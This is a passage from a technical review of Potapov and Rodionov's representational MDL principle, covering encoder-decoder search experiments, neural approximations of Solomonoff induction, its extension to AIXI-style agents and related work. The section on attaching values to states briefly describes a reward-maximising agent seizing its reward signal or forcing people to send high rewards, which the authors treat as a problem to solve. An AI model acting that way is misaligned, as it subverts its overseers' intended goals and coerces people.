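| Doubled strings, such as 00010001 | Good solution in 25% of runs | Good solution in 25% of runs |
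| Six digits with the third and fourth equal, such as 307718 | No solution | Encoder BK removes one of the equal digits, decoder KBbW restores it |

For the set of ten identical strings, the ideal decoder is the string itself, with empty descriptions, for a total of eight symbols. RSearch's answer takes 44 symbols, four for the decoder and four for each description. SS'-Search's answer takes 17, plus six for the encoder. Potapov and Rodionov count the SS'-Search result as a success, although it is not ideal either.

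They attribute RSearch's trouble to the way genetic programming makes changes. To improve its answer, RSearch would have to move a symbol from the descriptions into the decoder. But changing the decoder from 1110 to 11100 makes every output 111000101, and the outputs stay wrong until all ten descriptions change too. With SS'-Search, a single change to the encoder can correct all ten descriptions.

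This explanation fits the mirrored digits better than the formulas for search effort do. The encoder and each description have three symbols, so by the formulas SS'-Search should have reduced that effort only by a factor equal to the number of strings. Its advantage probably came mostly from giving genetic programming a series of small improvements to follow.

### How strong the evidence is

Potapov and Rodionov conclude that the efficiency of universal induction "can be considerably increased". Their experiments show that adding an encoder can make some problems solvable, but they don't measure the size of the gain. Potapov and Rodionov tested only a few sets of short strings, which they chose themselves, and their paper reports only one success rate and no running times.

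SS'-Search found no solution for strings of one repeated digit with varying lengths, such as 00, 111 and 0000. It also failed on strings like 1221333, where every 2 belongs to a pair and every 3 to a group of three. Potapov and Rodionov attribute such failures partly to the complicated expressions that varying lengths require in combinatory logic. The method also failed on strings such as 491234 and 568485, whose first and last digits match. Varying lengths can't explain this failure, since these strings all have six digits. The method had solved a very similar problem with adjacent matching digits.

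At the following year's conference, Arthur Franz presented a benchmark that left much less room for choosing favourable examples, because it used the outputs of every Turing machine with two or three states. Franz's method, which builds a network of functions step by step, compressed all the sequences from two-state machines and 80 per cent of those from three-state machines. The result is not directly comparable with SS'-Search because Franz's method dealt with single sequences.

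More fundamentally, SS'-Search needs an encoder that is both short and fast, and some decoders may not have one. For example, a decoder that multiplies two prime numbers is simple, but its encoder has to factor the product, which takes enormous computation when the primes are large. A decoder that halts on every input always has a short encoder, which can be an exhaustive search with the decoder built in, but that search is extremely slow. The formula 2^(l(S) + l(S')) ignores running time, so it understates the computation such an encoder requires.

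Whether efficient universal induction is possible even in principle depends on unresolved questions in complexity theory. In *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) construct an efficient universal algorithm for predicting sequences that randomised programs can generate efficiently, but it relies on an assumption about time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within a time limit. Potapov had not solved the problem by 2018, when the subtitle of the talk *Universality and efficient inference* (2018) called it "a stumbling block of all approaches to AGI".

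### Training networks in advance

Later researchers did the heavy computation in advance by training a neural network on the outputs of many random programs before applying it to real data. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs in a minimal language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. They proved that a network trained this way would approach Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, given unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect learning.

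Larger networks predicted better. Some of what they learned also carried over to other tasks, although accuracy on algorithmic problems such as reversing a string improved only slightly. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did poorly on sequences longer than the 256 symbols used in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

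Both approaches replace a search for each new item with one run of a fixed program. An encoder does this for a single representation, whereas the network is meant to cover all computable patterns. The network outputs probabilities for the next symbol, not a separate decoder or description. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a more recent network that approximates the MDL principle, which is closer to Potapov's criterion.

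*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that in Grau-Moya and colleagues' work, the program generator supplies the algorithmic structure, while ordinary optimisation trains the network. This is a fair description, and it makes the choice of programs important. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that changing the sampling probabilities preserves universality as long as every program remains possible. A better choice of probabilities gave them 137 times as many interesting programs.

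Other groups have since changed the source of the training data. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, passed random characters repeatedly through neural networks with random weights and trained a transformer on the results. The transformer could then predict real text and code better than chance without having seen any, and larger versions did better. This pre-training also sped up later training on real data. On some test sets, however, the transformer predicted less accurately than a simple model that uses at most the five preceding characters.

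In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the programs, rewarding it for those whose outputs extended what the predictor had recently been learning. Predictions of real text, images and music improved much faster with computing power than when the programs came from a fixed distribution that favours short ones. In a sample of 164 million programs from that distribution, Cowsik and colleagues found arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The program-writing network had produced all of these by round 512. As with the combinators, progress depended on which programs were tried first, even though every program was available. Cowsik and colleagues have tested only small networks, with fewer than 25 million parameters.

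Such networks also lose part of Solomonoff's guarantee. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) named imperfect training as an open problem for the theory, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) worked out its effect. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's average loss exceeds that of the ideal predictor. For a data source whose shortest program has K bits, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of order K. Imperfect training can add an error of order η × 2^K in the worst case. If η is 0.001, the added error is about 1 for a 10-bit source and about a million for a 30-bit one, up to a constant factor.

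The extra error is only of order η when averaged over sources in proportion to their weight in training. Complex sources are so rare there that a network can fail badly on them and still have a low average error. With an explicit encoder and decoder, a learner can check for such failures by reconstructing each new item, and can return to a slower search when the reconstruction doesn't match.

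## Extension to general agents, and reception in the AGI community

So far the learner only had to explain or predict data. A general agent also has to act. The standard mathematical model of such an agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed in a series of papers leading to a 2005 book. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a complete model of a superintelligent agent. In a 2012 conference paper, Potapov and Rodionov tried to fit the RMDL principle into AIXI, which they write as AIξ.

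At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an input, part of which is a reward. It considers every program q that would have produced all its past inputs from its past actions. Each such program is a possible model of the environment, with the usual weight of 2^(−l(q)). AIXI then takes the first action of the plan p with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−l(q)) V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total future reward that plan p would earn if q were the true environment.

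Suppose only two programs fit the history. In the 20-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the 22-bit program, the right button gives a reward of 3 and the left button gives nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4, the right button scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI presses the left. If the right button's reward in the longer program were 5, AIXI would press the right button.

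### Splitting the agent's history

Each environment program q in AIXI has to account for the agent's whole history, which makes it long and very hard to find. Potapov and Rodionov first simplify AIXI by keeping only the shortest q instead of the weighted sum. They then cut the history into segments and replace q with a shared representation S and a short program qᵢ for each segment. The agent can search for each qᵢ separately, which saves as much work as RSearch does with a collection of images.

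The split creates a new problem for an agent, which has to predict the consequences of its actions. If the segment programs are truly independent, the first hundred give no information about the next one, so the agent cannot choose between plans even though it can explain its past.

For example, suppose the segments are 16-bit doubled strings, like those in the derivation, and their first halves count upwards: 00000001, 00000010, 00000011. The doubling program shortens every segment but does not favour any of the 256 doubled strings as the next one. A second-level representation takes the descriptions as its data and captures the rule "add one each time". It predicts 00000100, which the doubling program turns into 0000010000000100.

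Each further level works in the same way, compressing only the models μ from the level below. The noise δ is not passed up because it is assumed to contain no regularity, so any pattern wrongly treated as noise at one level is unavailable to the levels above.

### Why building one level at a time can fail

With m levels, and leaving out the representations themselves, the full description of the history takes

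l(δ₁) + l(δ₂) + … + l(δₘ) + l(μₘ) bits

The total includes the noise from every level but only the topmost model, since each lower model can be rebuilt from the level above. A learner that builds the first level in isolation from the second minimises l(μ₁) + l(δ₁) instead, which counts the full length of a model that the second level might later compress. The invented figures below show the effect.

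| First-level choice | Model (bits) | Noise (bits) | First-level total | Model after second-level compression | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 110 | 20 | 60 |

The procedure chooses A because its description is 10 bits shorter at the first level, although B would have saved 40 bits overall. The procedure is greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. Searching all levels at once would find B, but would require the enormous search that the split was meant to avoid.

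Potapov and Rodionov's remedy borrows from adaptive resonance theory, Stephen Grossberg's account of how expectations and incoming signals interact in the brain. Each level keeps several candidate models, and models on different levels support or suppress one another until a compatible set remains. The formula for the total description length determines the strength of the support. In the table, the first level would keep both A and B, and the second level's short description of B would count in B's favour. This helps only if the first level keeps B. The 2012 paper gives no rule for how many candidates to keep and reports no experiment with the scheme.

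### Three gaps in the extension

The first gap concerns splitting the data. Unlike a set of images, an agent's history is a single sequence, and dividing it into segments makes the description longer. Potapov and Rodionov accept the longer description in return for less computation. But a criterion that counts only bits cannot justify this trade, because the description is shortest when the history is left as one segment.

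The second gap, running time, is therefore closely related. Potapov and Rodionov describe the RMDL principle as a special case in which computing costs are constant, and they suggest a general version based on Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Under this measure, a program 10 bits shorter than another is preferred only if it takes less than 1,024 times as long to run. Such a criterion could in principle justify a split, but Potapov and Rodionov left its development to future work.

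The third gap concerns actions. People think of opening a door rather than of single muscle movements, and an agent could also plan in larger units. With four elementary actions and ten steps, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible plans. With six routines of five steps each, a ten-step plan uses two routines, so there are only 36. Adding the routines to the elementary actions instead of replacing them would increase the number of plans. Description length offers little help in choosing the routines, because it measures how briefly one can write down a given record, whereas a good routine has to contain useful actions and shorten the search for a plan. Potapov and Rodionov say that no criterion for such routines existed, and they offer representations of actions only as an idea.

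### Attaching values to states

Potapov and Rodionov (2013) found another use for representations. An agent that maximises reward may seize control of the reward signal, or force people to send high rewards, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, they propose that an agent should value states of the world and use rewards only to learn which states are valuable.

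AIXI has no obvious place to attach such values, because its environment models are arbitrary programs with no marked states. The segment descriptions qᵢ can provide one. Once the agent has a representation S, it can learn a value for each description and then pursue valuable descriptions instead of reward. If S changed, however, the old values would no longer refer to anything definite. The 2013 proposal therefore keeps the lower levels fixed and adds new ones above them, using the lower-level values to guide the learning of the higher ones. This restricts the RMDL principle, which would replace S whenever new data made another representation shorter.

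The experiment used artificial worlds with one starting state followed by ten levels of five states each. Every move earned a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, comparable to bodily pleasure. One action on the last level also brought a "social" penalty of 100. The agent used SARSA, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. After training, the experimenters stored the table, changed the somatic rewards at random and compared three agents. The first still received the social penalty. The other two did not, but the third added the stored values to its new rewards. The results table shows what the paper calls the percentage of bad states.

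| World | Penalty continues | Penalty stops | Penalty stops, stored values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Random outcomes | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random outcomes, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The stored values worked about as well as a continuing penalty, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. A trip through the world takes 11 actions and includes the bad one at most once, so the bad action can't make up more than about 9 per cent of all actions. The 78.4 can't be the percentage of trips either, because the penalties alone would then average about −7 per action, and the paper reports an average total reward of −1.14. The average rewards support the same ranking, with 0.073 for the first agent in that world and 0.076 for the third.

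In this experiment, the experimenters supplied the list of states, and the agent learned only a table of values for them, not a representation. The results show that learned values can persist after the rewards that produced them are gone, which Potapov and Rodionov themselves call an expected result. The experiment did not test whether descriptions chosen for brevity would be a good basis for assigning value. There is reason to doubt it, since a genuine smile and a forced one may differ by only a few bits, and an agent whose representation treats that difference as noise would assign both the same value.

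Another test in the paper comes closer to the RMDL principle. It compared two formats for recording an agent's history, one of which assumed that a second agent was present. The two-agent format gave a longer description at first because it had to include the other agent's learning method and rewards. As the history grew, that description became the shorter of the two, so description length could reveal the other agent's presence. The experimenters again supplied both formats and did not try to search for them.

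In a further test, the first agent estimated what the second one wanted by repeating an action and counting how often the second agent then returned to the same state. The second agent earned almost as much reward when the first acted on these estimates as when the first acted on the second's true rewards.

### Reception

The 2012 volume of *Artificial General Intelligence* contains 34 of the 80 papers submitted to that year's conference in Oxford, including the RMDL paper and Potapov's companion paper on algorithmic probability. Potapov was not on the programme committee. The conference accepted the papers on combinators and specialization over the next two years. In 2015 he was one of two programme chairs and gave a tutorial on the MDL principle, according to that year's volume. Goertzel, Iklé and Potapov (2021) list him as a programme chair again, by then at the AI organisation SingularityNET.

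This record shows that Potapov was well established in a small research community, but not that others used his principle. Citations are better evidence of use. Franz's *Toward Tractable Universal Induction Through Recursive Program Learning* (2015) cites the combinator paper only in passing, as one of several approaches that are practical to run but not general.

The clearest case of influence came later. Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019), in *A theory of incremental compression*, say that SS'-Search, the joint search for an encoder and a decoder, inspired their central idea. They look for a short program f, called a feature, and a program f′ that extracts a shorter description r from the data x. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

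f(f′(x)) = x and l(f) + l(r) < l(x)

Here f is the decoder and f′ is the encoder. A string of 1,000 ones, a zero and 200 irregular bits is 1,201 bits long. The encoder counts the ones and copies the rest, which might leave a description r of 220 bits. If the decoder takes 30 bits, the total falls to 250. The method then looks for a feature of r and repeats this until it can compress no further.

This procedure is also greedy, but Franz and colleagues prove that if each step uses the shortest feature that compresses the data at all, the length of the final description is within a logarithmic margin of the Kolmogorov complexity. Choosing a feature that is d bits too long wastes at most about d bits. They also pass the noise on to the next step, in case it contains a pattern that a later feature can capture, whereas Potapov and Rodionov's hierarchy does not pass it on.

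The guarantee is limited because no program can always find the shortest feature, and some data may have no features of useful size. Franz and colleagues acknowledge that their theory of compression may hold only "for our universe" and not universally. The theory also deals mainly with a single string, so it does not repair the hierarchy for a whole collection. They cite the 2014 paper on specialization but not the 2012 paper on the RMDL principle. They took up the search method but had their own criterion for judging the results.

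### The case for weak hypotheses

Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the preference for short descriptions altogether. Bennett (2025) defines intelligence in terms of adaptation. An earlier paper for the 2023 AGI conference, *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, sets out this objection. Bennett prefers the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities while still separating right from wrong answers in the cases already seen. Bennett proves that, if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising, while choosing the shortest is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In tests on binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest.

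The objection applies to description length in general, and part of it is hard to deny, since a rule's length depends on how someone writes it down. But the proof depends on treating all tasks as equally likely, while universal induction assumes that simple regularities are more common, and mathematics alone cannot establish which assumption fits the world.

A stronger reply is specific to the RMDL principle, whose data are collections of items with no wrong answers to exclude. Selecting by weakness alone would always favor the program that copies its input, because that program rules out nothing. This would happen even for the thousand doubled strings, which the doubling program describes in far fewer bits. Weakness could help to choose between representations with similar totals, but could not replace the total.

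### Similar sums in other work

Other researchers have built working systems that also count the length of a shared part plus the individual items. A well-known earlier example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It solves a set of tasks by writing a program for each, then adds fragments that recur in the solutions to a shared library. A 12-symbol fragment that appears in five programs takes up 60 symbols, but only 17 if it is defined once and called by a one-symbol name. The library corresponds to the representation and each program to a description. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to suggest which parts of the library to use for a new task. The network partly fills the role of Potapov and Rodionov's encoder, but it guides the search for a program, whereas their encoder replaces that search.

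In 2025, Sébastien Ferré applied the MDL principle to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule connecting a few example pairs of coloured grids. The shared part is a model of the grids in one puzzle, and the items are the example grids. Ferré designed the vocabulary of patterns by hand, so the method resembles Gurov and Potapov's comparison of tissue scans more than a search for new representations. DreamCoder is closer to the second clause of the RMDL principle because its library grows with experience.

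Anyone who applies Bayes's rule to many data sets with a common source arrives at a similar sum, with one term for what the data sets share and one for each data set. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that either project borrowed from Potapov.

### Potapov's later position

Potapov's own work moved towards probabilistic programming, in which a person writes a program containing random choices and a general procedure infers which choices would explain the data. Potapov, Vita Batishcheva and Rodionov presented a poster at the 2015 conference on using the MDL principle in probabilistic programming. Such a program acts much like a decoder and the inferred choices like a description, so the person who writes it is again supplying the representation. Inference remained difficult, as Potapov acknowledged in a 2018 talk.
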